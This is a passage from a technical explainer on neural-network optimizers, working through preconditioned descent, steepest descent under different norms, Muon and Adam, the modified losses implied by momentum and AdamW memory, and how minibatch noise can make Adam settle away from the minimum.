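A preconditioner with entries off the diagonal removes the guarantee for single parameters as well. Take

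$$P = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Pg = \begin{pmatrix}0.55\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second parameter has a negative slope, so gradient descent would raise it. The preconditioned step lowers it instead, which contributes $+0.2\eta$ to the change in loss. The first parameter contributes $-0.55\eta$, so the loss still falls by $0.35\eta$.

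The total must fall because $P$ is positive definite, meaning $\langle g, Pg\rangle > 0$ for every nonzero $g$. The directions along which the step can't go uphill are now the ones that $P$ rescales without turning. Here they are $(1,1)$, which $P$ multiplies by 1.9, and $(1,-1)$, which it multiplies by 0.1.

Natural gradient descent produces preconditioners like this because it measures the size of a step by the change in the network's outputs rather than in its parameters. Its $P$ is the inverse of a matrix $M$, which *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) describes as a Gram matrix. Each entry of $M$ measures how strongly the effects of a pair of parameters overlap. In the example, the off-diagonal entries are about −4.7, so the two parameters have largely opposite effects on the outputs. Lowering both together changes the outputs little, so the optimizer can take a long step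 in that direction.

The full matrix for a large network would be far too big to store, so practical methods work layer by layer. K-FAC approximates the natural gradient with two small matrices per layer, one from the covariance of the layer's inputs and one from the covariance of the gradients at its outputs. It multiplies the layer's gradient matrix $G$ by their inverses, one on each side, much as Shampoo does with its own two matrices. Both steps have the form $-\eta\,AGB$ with $A$ and $B$ positive definite, and they lower the loss at the rate

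$$\langle G, AGB\rangle = \lVert A^{1/2} G B^{1/2}\rVert^2 .$$

This is positive whenever $G$ is nonzero, but individual weights can still move uphill.

Under heavy-ball momentum, a parameter can raise the loss only by as much as it has already lowered it. Under a full preconditioner, a parameter can raise the loss without having lowered it first, because another parameter can offset the increase at the same time.

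A positive definite preconditioner is in fact a very weak requirement. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove the converse of the descent guarantee. If a learning rule moves the parameters at velocity $u$ and lowers the loss at every moment, the rule is a positive definite matrix times the negative gradient. They construct the inverse of that matrix explicitly:

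$$M = \frac{g g^\top}{-\langle g, u\rangle} + \sum_k w_k w_k^\top ,$$

where the vectors $w_k$ span all directions perpendicular to $u$. Multiplying $M$ by $u$ gives exactly $-g$.

By this theorem, an optimizer that always increases one parameter, whatever its slope, still counts as preconditioned gradient descent if its changes to the rest of the network lower the loss by enough to compensate. An optimizer of this form can therefore still favor one component, depending on how it chooses $P$. Adam, Shampoo and K-FAC compute their matrices by formulas that single out no component in advance, so a component could gain an advantage only through the statistics of its own gradients and inputs. Surace and colleagues make a similar point about neuroscience, where a gradient theory with a freely chosen metric predicts little about the path of learning.

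### Steepest descent under different norms

The gradient is often called the direction of steepest descent. The steepest direction is the one in which a step of a given size lowers the loss most, so it depends on how one measures size. A norm is a rule for measuring size, and *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that Adam and Shampoo, without their running averages, are steepest descent under two different norms.

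| Size of a step | Steepest direction | Fall in loss for a step of size 1 | Related optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | $-g/\lVert g\rVert$ | length of $g$ | Gradient descent |
| Largest change in any parameter | $-\operatorname{sign}(g)$ | sum of all $\lvert g_i\rvert$ | Adam |
| Spectral norm of the change in a weight matrix | $-UV^\top$ | sum of singular values of $G$ | Shampoo, Muon |

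For $g = (3,-1)$, a step of Euclidean length 1 lowers the loss by at most $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$, to first order. If instead each parameter can move by at most 1, the best step is $(-1, +1)$, which lowers the loss by 4. Under this limit, moving one parameter doesn't reduce how far the other can move, so even a parameter with a small slope should move the full distance. This is why sign descent uses only the signs of the slopes.

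The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can lengthen any input vector. It limits how much a weight change can alter a layer's output. Bernstein and Newhouse prove for a linear model with squared error that the loss after a change $\Delta W$ is at most

$$L + \langle G, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{d_{\text{in}}}{2\,d_{\text{out}}}\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_{\text{spectral}}^2 ,$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Minimizing this upper bound gives a step along $-UV^\top$. The proof doesn't cover deep networks.

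Sign descent captures much of Adam's advantage, but not all of it. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, trained language models of 160 million parameters and tuned each method carefully. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on minibatches, reached a perplexity of 53.6 with momentum, while Adam reached 21.9. Sign descent with momentum reached 23.2, closing 96 percent of the gap, but Adam matched that result with only three quarters of the training budget. The switch to signs can't explain Adam's performance by itself, because sign descent without momentum reached only 36.8, worse than the 33.4 that SGD with momentum reached once its largest coordinate updates were capped.

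### How Muon builds its step

With momentum switched off, Muon applies the spectral rule to one layer's gradient $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ and sets every nonzero singular value (the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$) to 1. For example,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.5\\ 3.5 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $G$ are 4.5 and 0.5. To first order, a step of $-\eta\,UV^\top$ lowers the loss by $\eta$ times their sum, or $5\eta$. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) gives a short proof that no other step with the same spectral norm does better.

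In this example, Muon moves one weight uphill. The top right entry has slope 0.5, and Muon raises it by $0.6\eta$, which changes the loss by $+0.3\eta$ to first order. The other three entries together contribute $-5.3\eta$. Muon can't move uphill along the singular directions of $G$, because each contributes minus its singular value times $\eta$. Gradient descent would move nine times as far along the stronger singular direction as along the weaker one, while Muon moves equally far along both. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) links this equal movement to a change in which features a network learns.

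Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. It first divides the matrix by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies a polynomial several times. The simplest version is

$$X \leftarrow 1.5\,X - 0.5\,XX^\top X ,$$

which replaces each singular value $\sigma$ by $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$. In the example the smaller one starts at 0.11 and climbs to 0.16, 0.25, 0.36, 0.52 and 0.71 in five rounds, while the larger one stays close to 1. Muon uses a polynomial of higher degree that climbs faster. According to *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum* (2026), such routines change only the singular values and leave the singular directions alone. As long as the values stay positive, even a rough approximation lowers the loss to first order.

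Xu warns against classing Muon as a second-order method, because it never estimates the curvature of the loss. The spectral norm may not explain Muon's success either. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) reports that random or inverted singular values work as well as equal ones. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) finds that in a controlled language-modelling test, models learn more per token with Shampoo, which adds averaged matrices on either side of a Muon-like step, than with Muon. Moving equally along every singular direction is therefore a good rule, but not the best possible one.

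If $G$ has singular values of exactly zero, the steepest step is not unique. *Move on Muon* (2026) shows that adding movement along the zero directions, within a size limit, does not change the first-order fall in loss. Muon's formula adds no such movement. Sign descent could likewise move a parameter with zero slope without changing the first-order fall, but it leaves the parameter still. A different rule for choosing among the steepest steps would let a component move even when its movement had no first-order effect on the shared loss.

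Adam can move the parameters along some directions in which the loss has zero slope, when those directions combine several parameters. For example, suppose the gradient is $g = (1,-1)$ and Adam scales its components by $(0.1, 1)$. The slope along $(1,1)$ is zero, but a step with learning rate $\eta$ raises $\theta_1+\theta_2$ by $0.9\eta$. The average of a language model's embeddings can drift in this way.

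### Adam depends on the choice of coordinates

Rotating the axes of parameter space doesn't change the path gradient descent takes, but it can change Adam's. For example, when the gradient is $g = (3,-1)$, sign descent on the original axes changes the parameters by $-\eta$ and $+\eta$. On axes along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the same gradient has coordinates 1.41 and 2.83, so sign descent takes a step of $-\eta$ along each axis. In the original coordinates, that step lowers the first parameter by $1.41\eta$ and leaves the second unchanged.

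Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested whether Adam's choice of axes matters in practice. At each step they rotated the gradient, let Adam compute its update in the rotated space and rotated the update back. The network and its loss stayed the same, so only Adam's axes changed. A random rotation of the entire parameter space slowed training by 16 percent for a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters and by 96 percent for a small vision transformer. It barely slowed ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier.

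The damage depended on which parameters the rotation mixed. Rotations confined to single layers hurt less than global ones. Rotations among the weights leading into the same neuron did no significant harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Adam's advantage on transformers therefore seems to come mostly from giving different neurons and layers different step sizes. Adam also did better than usual when run along the singular directions of each layer's gradient, which Maes and colleagues recomputed every 200 steps. SOAP similarly runs Adam along the main directions of Shampoo's matrices.

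A random rotation mixes parameters that have large gradients with parameters that have small ones. Maes and colleagues found that Adam's second-moment estimates became more alike under global rotation, so its scaling differs less between parameters. But rotation must also affect Adam in some other way. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024), Adam did worse on a rotated GPT-2 loss than AdaSGD, a variant with one shared scaling factor for all parameters. If rotation only evened out the factors, the two should have performed about equally.

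Xie and colleagues propose that Adam does well when the sum of the absolute values of the loss's second derivatives is small. That sum depends on the axes, and it rose in the experiments where rotation slowed Adam down. An older assumption, that no single coordinate of the gradient is very large, does not explain the slowdown. Maes and colleagues measured a largest coordinate of 0.883 on the normal axes and 0.015 after a global rotation of the gradients at the same checkpoint, so rotation should have helped Adam under that assumption, but it slowed Adam down.

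Singh shows that Adam's steps can depend on differences that have no effect on what a network computes. An attention head's query and key matrices affect its attention scores only through their product, so rotating both together doesn't change the network's outputs. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as copies that differed by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training with Adam, the query–key products of the rotated pairs differed by 56 percent.

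Muon and Shampoo treat such rotated copies alike, apart from rounding errors, because rotating a layer's inputs or outputs only rotates the step they take. A rotation that mixed arbitrary weights would change the step in other ways.

Smaller steps don't remove Adam's dependence on its axes. Singh also fitted matrix models to four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point. As Adam's learning rate fell, its distance from gradient descent shrank but levelled off at 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different learning rates. The remaining difference comes from the direction of Adam's steps, not their length.

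How a circuit is spread over the parameters can therefore affect how fast it grows. Suppose two circuits use separate parameters, and the loss has a slope of −1 along each circuit's direction. One circuit depends on a single weight and the other equally on 100 weights. Gradient descent strengthens both at the same rate. Sign descent strengthens the second ten times as fast, because each of its 100 weights moves as far as the first circuit's only weight. This spread is a property of the circuit and could last throughout training, as the third condition for independent gain requires. But the second condition fails, because each circuit grows by lowering the shared loss.

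### No underlying function, but no cycles

One might hope that every preconditioned optimizer secretly follows the slope of some other function. In ordinary coordinates this is usually false, even for a fixed diagonal $P$. If a velocity field $F$ is minus the gradient of a function, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so its cross-derivatives must match:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial\theta_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial\theta_i} .$$

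For $F_i = -p_i g_i$, the left side is $-p_i H_{ij}$ and the right side is $-p_j H_{ij}$, where $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to both parameters. The two sides differ whenever $H_{ij}$ is nonzero and $p_i \neq p_j$. For example, if $H_{12} = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.1$ and $p_2 = 1$, the two sides are −0.05 and −0.5.

The mismatch means that if $F$ were a force, an object carried clockwise around a square with sides of length 1 would gain 0.45 units of energy on each lap. A force that came from a potential would add no net energy over a lap. For fixed factors, the mismatch disappears in the rescaled coordinates $\varphi$. Surace and colleagues note more generally that a field can be a gradient under one metric and not under another.

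This circulation might seem to let a component gain a little on every lap, but the parameters can't complete a lap. With infinitely small steps, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\langle g, Pg\rangle ,$$

which is negative wherever the gradient is nonzero. If the parameters ever returned to an earlier position, the loss would have to equal its earlier value, yet it would have fallen all the way round. The argument holds even if $P$ changes with position or time, provided it remains positive definite.

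Cycles can appear when there is no shared loss. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one player adjusts $x$ to lower $xy$ and the other adjusts $y$ to lower $-xy$. The point $(x,y)$ circles the origin forever, because whatever lowers one player's loss raises the other's. A preconditioned network, by contrast, has a single loss that falls at every point, even if some components move much more than others.

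Steps of finite size weaken the argument. Sign descent on $\tfrac12\theta^2$ with $\eta = 0.1$ can jump from 0.05 to −0.05 and back indefinitely, because its steps don't shrink as the slope does. *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer* (2022) finds such two-step cycles for Adam on a simple quadratic loss. *PolarGrad* (2025) points out a similar problem in Muon, which omits a factor, the sum of singular values, that would shorten its steps as the gradient shrinks. *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (2026) shows that Muon can fail to converge on bowl-shaped losses of limited steepness, which may have sharp creases. In the sign-descent example, the jumps are as long as the learning rate, so lowering it towards the end of training shrinks them.

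## Does an optimizer's memory of past gradients amount to a different loss?

Momentum and Adam compute each step partly from gradients at earlier parameter values. If the parameters move slowly, those earlier values are close to the current ones and lie in a predictable direction from them, so the current values nearly determine the old gradients. An optimizer with memory should then behave almost like one without memory that descends a slightly different loss.

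If an optimizer's memory of past gradients amounts to a modified loss, much of the guarantee for plain gradient descent would apply to that loss. No parameter's movement could raise the modified loss to first order, even if it raised $L$.

### Removing the memory from momentum

In *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) turn this idea into a general method. They treat every past gradient as if it had been computed at the current parameters, then add a correction for how far the parameters have moved since.

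At step $n$, heavy ball moves the parameters by

$$-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{n}\beta^k\, g(\theta_{n-k}) .$$

If every gradient in the sum equals the current $g$, the step converges to $-\eta g/(1-\beta)$, which is ten times the plain gradient step when $\beta = 0.9$.

To find the correction, note that each recent step was also about $-\eta g/(1-\beta)$. The position $k$ steps ago was therefore

$$\theta_{n-k} \approx \theta_n + \frac{k\eta}{1-\beta}\, g ,$$

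and the gradient there was

$$g(\theta_{n-k}) \approx g + \frac{k\eta}{1-\beta}\, Hg ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The sum of $k\beta^k$ over all $k$ is $\beta/(1-\beta)^2$, so the whole step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{1-\beta}\left(g + \frac{\eta\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\, Hg\right).$$

Since $Hg$ is half the gradient of $\lVert g\rVert^2$, the bracket is the gradient of a single function:

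$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, the added coefficient is $45\eta$. Cattaneo and Shigida prove that over a fixed training time (the number of steps times $\eta$), the positions under the two rules differ by at most a constant times $\eta^2$. The proof covers any optimizer whose memory fades fast enough and whose update is a smooth function of past positions.

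Suppose a loss has curvature 1 and $\eta = 0.001$. Without the correction, each step would reduce the parameter's distance to the minimum by 1 percent. The correction raises this to 1.09 percent, and the next term in the series raises it to 1.107 percent. The exact figure for heavy ball, after the initial transient, is 1.113 percent. The rate is higher than 1 percent because momentum includes gradients from earlier steps, when the slope was steeper.

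The added term penalizes steepness. To first order, shifting the parameters by a small distance can raise the loss by at most $\lVert g\rVert$ times that distance, so the penalty favors regions where small shifts raise the loss less. Many researchers associate such flat regions with better performance on new data, though Cattaneo and Shigida describe the evidence as mixed.

A parameter's slope on $\tilde L$ can have the opposite sign to its slope on $L$. With the same $\eta$ and $\beta$, suppose two parameters each have curvature 1, their cross-derivative is 0.5, and their current slopes on $L$ are 1 and −0.02. The correction adds $0.09\times(0.5-0.02) = 0.043$ to the second slope, which makes it +0.023 on $\tilde L$. Momentum therefore moves both parameters downhill on $\tilde L$, although lowering the second one now raises $L$. The first parameter has been falling by about 0.01 per step,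 and each step reduced the second parameter's slope by about 0.005, so that slope was still positive five steps ago.

### When the equivalence is exact

For momentum on the full training set, a later theorem replaces the approximation with an exact statement. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, which they revised in October 2026, consider the full state of heavy ball: a position $\theta$ together with a momentum $m$. For small enough $\eta$, there is a set of states in which the position alone fixes the momentum, at a value close to $g/(1-\beta)$. A run that starts in this set stays in it, and its positions obey

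$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{1-\beta}\,\nabla L_\eta(\theta)$$

exactly, for one unchanging modified loss $L_\eta$. Kovachki and Stuart had already proved that the set exists. The new result is that the correction to the step is the gradient of a function, which a general correction need not be.

Training normally starts with zero momentum, which puts it outside the set, but it approaches the set exponentially fast. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by a factor only slightly above $\beta$. In the one-parameter example the factor is 0.91, so less than a ten-thousandth of the initial distance remains after 100 steps. The run never quite enters the set, and its slow start can leave it displaced by an amount of order $\eta$ from a run that started in the set.

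$L_\eta$ has no closed formula, but its leading terms are those of $\tilde L$. Cattaneo and Shigida also prove that, for small enough $\eta$, $L_\eta$ and $L$ have zero gradient at the same points. At each of these points, the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards is the same for both losses, as are the numbers in which it curves downwards and stays flat. Momentum therefore can't create a new minimum where some component would be stronger, or remove an existing one. It can only change the network's path and so which minimum the network reaches.

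The theorem assumes that the first three derivatives of the loss are bounded and that the third varies smoothly. ReLU networks break this assumption because their slopes jump. A quadratic loss also breaks it because its slope grows without limit, but Cattaneo and Shigida find the attracting set directly in that case.

The equivalence also depends on keeping the steps discrete. Theorists often replace an optimizer's steps with a smooth path through nearly the same positions. With the first correction included, the path for heavy ball at $\beta = 0.9$ follows the gradient of $L + 47.5\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$. Memory accounts for $45\eta$ of this coefficient, and the length of the steps accounts for $2.5\eta$.

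The next correction is in general not the gradient of any function. It is a weighted sum of $HHg$ and a vector built from third derivatives, which is a gradient for every loss only if $HHg$ has exactly twice the weight of the other vector. Cattaneo and Shigida's formulas give a ratio of 2.002 for heavy ball at $\beta = 0.9$ and 4 for plain gradient descent. Since the mismatch also occurs without momentum, it comes from approximating discrete steps with a smooth path and doesn't show that momentum adds a force of its own.

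### The range of validity

For a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, the rewriting requires

$$\eta\lambda < (1-\sqrt\beta)^2 ,$$

which is about 0.0026 at $\beta = 0.9$. Below this limit, a parameter that starts from rest approaches the minimum without crossing it. Above the limit it overshoots, as in the earlier worked example, where $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ was 38 times too large.

Overshooting rules out any modified loss that depends on position alone. A parameter that arrives exactly at the minimum with momentum left over keeps going, while one that starts there at rest never moves. The next step differs even though the position is the same, so no function of position can produce both. In this range, only the energy argument still gives a limit on how far a component can climb.

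Within the range, momentum departs only slightly from plain descent. On a bowl-shaped quadratic, a run in the attracting set multiplies the slope by 10 along directions with almost no curvature and by up to 19.5 along directions whose curvature is near the limit, so the largest factor is at most 1.95 times the smallest. By the Kantorovich bound used earlier for preconditioners, no direction can then raise $L$ in one step, to first order, by more than 2.8 percent of the total fall.

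Ordinary training leaves this range in at least some directions. The sharpness under full-batch heavy ball can settle near $3.8/\eta$, about 1,400 times the limit. Even the lower level that Andreyev and colleagues measured with small batches, $0.2/\eta$, is 76 times the limit. On a quadratic loss, each direction of curvature evolves separately, so the rewriting still holds for the flatter ones while the sharpest ones oscillate. In a network, the directions affect one another, and oscillations along the sharpest ones change the path of training. The modified loss therefore describes slow movement through flat regions well, but it describes training at the edge of stability poorly.

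### Momentum with minibatches

Minibatches change the loss at every step, so no single modified loss can reproduce heavy ball exactly. Cattaneo and Shigida prove that heavy ball started from zero momentum is exactly gradient descent on a sequence of modified losses, one per step. The condition is again that $\eta$ times the curvature stays within $(1-\sqrt\beta)^2$, now for every minibatch loss at every position. They also show that no weaker limit on the curvature is sufficient.

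This result is weaker than the full-batch theorem, because one could describe almost any single run as descent if the loss can change at every step. It is still informative because the same sequence of losses works from every starting position, so the losses depend on the data and their order but not on where the network began.

Averaging the correction over all orders of the training examples gives something easier to interpret:

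$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)(1+\beta)}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{B} .$$

$B$ is the batch size and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. For a large training set, the trace of $\Sigma$ divided by $B$ is the variance of the minibatch gradient summed over all parameters. Momentum thus also penalizes regions where gradients differ between examples. At $\beta = 0.9$, the coefficient on this variance is about $2.4\eta$, which is 1/19 of the coefficient on $\lVert g\rVert^2$. The variance penalty is still the larger of the two when the minibatch variance exceeds 19 times the squared gradient norm, as it may late in training when the average gradient is small.

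### AdamW and Lion

AdamW's two running averages cover different lengths of time. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the gradients in the numerator are on average 9 steps old and those in the denominator 19. Suppose a slope now equals 1 and has been falling by 0.01 per step. The numerator is then 1.09 and the denominator about 1.21, so the parameter moves by $0.90\eta$, compared with $\eta$ if the slope had been constant. AdamW therefore slows down where slopes are shrinking and speeds up where they are growing, which is the opposite of what heavy ball does.

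Cattaneo and Shigida's method turns this into a modified loss. Without its memory, AdamW is roughly sign descent, so $k$ steps ago the gradient was about $g + k\eta H\operatorname{sign}(g)$. The vector $H\operatorname{sign}(g)$ is the gradient of the one-norm $\lVert g\rVert_1$, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, and leaving out weight decay, the result is

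$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial_i\tilde L}{|g_i|}, \qquad \tilde L = L + \eta\left(\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\lVert g\rVert_1 .$$

This is preconditioned descent on $\tilde L$. Weight decay shrinks the parameters and also adds a term with the same bracketed coefficient to $\tilde L$. The coefficient on the one-norm is $-10\eta$ when $(\beta_1, \beta_2) = (0.9, 0.95)$ and $-990\eta$ when $(\beta_1, \beta_2) = (0.9, 0.999)$, which is the default in many software libraries.

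The sign matters because a negative coefficient rewards steepness. The one-norm approximates how much the loss could rise if every parameter shifted by a small fixed amount, and AdamW's memory hinders its reduction. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, first derived the one-norm term, for a smooth approximation to Adam. They also trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. The stronger the predicted reward for steepness, the worse the classifiers did on new images. That fits the theory, but changing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ also changes an optimizer in other ways.

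The figure of $-990\eta$ is uncertain because the derivation assumes that slopes change little over the optimizer's memory, which is about a thousand steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. At $\eta = 0.001$, the modified loss would be roughly $L - \lVert g\rVert_1$, which is not a small change, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) finds that minibatch noise adds terms that can offset the pull towards steep regions and can also reverse how it depends on $\beta_2$. The reversal occurs at a batch size of about twice the noise scale $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/\lVert g\rVert^2$. Raising $\beta_2$ above 0.9 strengthens the pull with much larger batches and weakens it with much smaller ones. In a 55-million-parameter transformer trained until it overfitted, a larger $\beta_2$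 mostly improved the best validation perplexity with small batches and worsened it with large ones. In a 280-million-parameter language model trained on its data only once, the effect of $\beta_2$ on sharpness reversed in a similar way between batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences.

Lion lacks this effect because it uses only the sign of its momentum. In the falling-slope example, the averaged gradient is 1.09 and the current one is 1, but both have the same sign, so memory changes nothing. To apply their method, Cattaneo and Shigida replace the sign function with a smooth curve. The resulting correction vanishes as the curve approaches the sign function, except for parameters whose slopes are close to zero. Memory still matters for those parameters because the momentum can keep its old sign for several steps after the slope changes sign.

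The table compares the terms that memory adds to the loss in full-batch training. Where a value is given, the momentum coefficients are 0.9. Nesterov momentum is a common variant of heavy ball that gives the current gradient extra weight.

| Optimizer | Quantity added to the loss | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ball | $\lVert g\rVert^2$ | $45\eta$ |
| Nesterov momentum | $\lVert g\rVert^2$ | $40.5\eta$ |
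| AdamW, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\lVert g\rVert_1$ | $-10\eta$ |
| AdamW, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\lVert g\rVert_1$ | $-990\eta$ |
| Lion | $\lVert g\rVert_1$ | 0, away from zero slopes |

Cattaneo and Shigida suggest that Lion's lack of a reward for steepness may partly explain why it outperformed AdamW on new data in several earlier tests. This difference can't be decisive, since ordinary Lion did worse than AdamW on the 100-million-parameter language model that Liang and colleagues trained.

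### Which components the added terms favor

$\lVert g\rVert^2$ sums the squared slopes of all the network's parameters, and $\lVert g\rVert_1$ sums their absolute values. Where the rewriting holds, each parameter moves against its own slope on the same modified loss, so no component has a separate objective. To first order, the update to parameter $i$ changes the modified loss by $-\eta(\partial_i\tilde L)^2/(1-\beta)$ under heavy ball and by $-\eta(\partial_i\tilde L)^2/|g_i|$ under AdamW, and neither change is ever positive.

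The added terms can still favor one component over another. Suppose two circuits would lower $L$ equally fast, but strengthening one makes the surrounding loss flatter and strengthening the other makes it steeper. Heavy ball strengthens the first circuit slightly faster, while AdamW with large batches and $\beta_2 > \beta_1$ favors the second. In both cases, the advantage comes from the circuit's effect on the gradient of the whole network. Under full-batch heavy ball, the advantage also fades as training approaches a minimum of $L$, because $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and its slope are both zero there.

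The variance penalty can persist where the average gradient is zero, because single examples can still have large gradients there. $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ can therefore differ between points with the same loss, and minibatch momentum can then favor the points with less gradient noise. The penalty still applies to the network as a whole.

AdamW is harder to describe as following one modified loss when $\varepsilon$ matters. In the version of Adam that Cattaneo and colleagues analyze, with $\varepsilon$ inside the square root, the coefficient on the added term varies only with the size of each parameter's own slope. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it runs from $-10\eta$ for large slopes to $+9\eta$ for very small ones and changes sign near $|g_i| = \sqrt\varepsilon$. The same added term can therefore push one parameter towards steeper regions and another towards flatter ones. A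 parameter's coefficient stays positive only while its slope is very small, and changing the parameter then does little to reduce $L$.

Minibatch noise also affects parameters differently. One of the noise terms that Cattaneo and Shigida derive for Adam is weighted by each parameter's own ratio of gradient variance to squared gradient. They replace these ratios with a network-wide average to obtain a single coefficient. That coefficient would be inaccurate for a component whose ratio is far above the average, perhaps one active only on rare inputs.

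## Does minibatch noise make Adam aim away from the minimum of the average loss?

With exact gradients, Adam can stop only where the gradient of the loss is zero. Minibatch noise can make it settle elsewhere, because Adam computes each scaling factor from the same noisy gradients that the factor multiplies. Its average step can therefore be nonzero where the average gradient is zero.

### A scaling factor correlated with its gradient

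Suppose the parameters stay fixed while Adam processes many random minibatches. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, a parameter's average step is $-\eta$ times

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{m}{\sqrt v}\right] = \mathbb{E}[m]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt v}\right] + \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(m, \frac{1}{\sqrt v}\right).$$

The average of $m$ is the average gradient, so the first term only rescales that gradient by a positive number. The covariance arises because a rare, large gradient moves $m$ strongly in its own direction and also raises $v$, so Adam divides by a larger number when $m$ is large. This reduces the effect of rare, large gradients more than that of common, small ones. Where the two kinds cancel in the average gradient, Adam's step therefore follows the common ones.

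If positive and negative gradients of each size are equally likely, Adam shrinks them by equal amounts and the covariance is zero, so the departure requires asymmetric noise. Stochastic gradient descent has no such covariance term because its learning rate doesn't depend on the minibatch.

### Sign steps settle at the median

The effect is strongest when Adam keeps no memory of past gradients. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, Adam becomes sign descent on the latest minibatch gradient. This limiting case is far from Adam's usual settings, but it is easy to work out.

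Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ predicts a number that is 0 in 90 percent of the training examples and 1 in the other 10 percent. The loss on an example $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, so the average loss is lowest at the mean, 0.1. At that point, an example with $x=0$ has gradient 0.1 and an example with $x=1$ has gradient −0.9. These gradients cancel when weighted by their frequencies.

The size of a sign step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. With one example per minibatch, nine steps in ten lower $\theta$ by $\eta$ and one raises it by $\eta$, so $\theta$ falls by $0.8\eta$ per step on average until it reaches 0, the median of the data. The average loss there is 0.050, compared with 0.045 at the minimum. Sign steps with single examples in effect minimize the average absolute error $|\theta - x|$, which is lowest at the median.

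With larger minibatches, $\theta$ settles at the median of the minibatch means, which is usually closer to the minimum. With 32 examples per minibatch, that median is 0.094. The error doesn't change smoothly with batch size, though, and even its direction can change. With seven examples, 52 percent of minibatches contain at least one 1, and $\theta$ settles at 1/7, or 0.143, which is above the minimum.

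### A problem on which Adam ends at the worst point

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that the same thing can also happen when Adam has memory. Their example has one parameter, confined to the interval from −1 to 1, and linear losses whose slopes repeat in the cycle $C, -1, -1$, with $C$ greater than 2. The average slope is positive, so the average loss is lowest at −1. They proved that Adam with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$ converges to +1, where the average loss is highest.

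For $C = 3$, this means $\beta_2 = 0.1$. Once $v$ has settled into a cycle, $\sqrt v$ is 2.86 on the step with the large slope and 1.31 and 1.04 on the next two. The large slope lowers the parameter by $1.05\eta$, and the two small slopes raise it by $0.76\eta$ and $0.97\eta$. Each cycle therefore raises the parameter by $0.68\eta$, whereas gradient descent would lower it by $\eta$.

This contradicted the convergence proof in the original Adam paper. The proof assumed that the effective learning rate, $\eta/\sqrt v$, never rises, but it does whenever $v$ decays after a large gradient. Reddi and his co-authors proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the square root of the largest $v$ so far. Once that maximum stops changing, the scaling factor no longer depends on the current minibatch.

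A $\beta_2$ of 0.1 is far below anything in common use. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, Adam fails on at least one problem, even if the slopes come in random order. The common choice of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$ satisfies that condition. Their construction uses a rare slope that must be larger the closer the settings are to 1.

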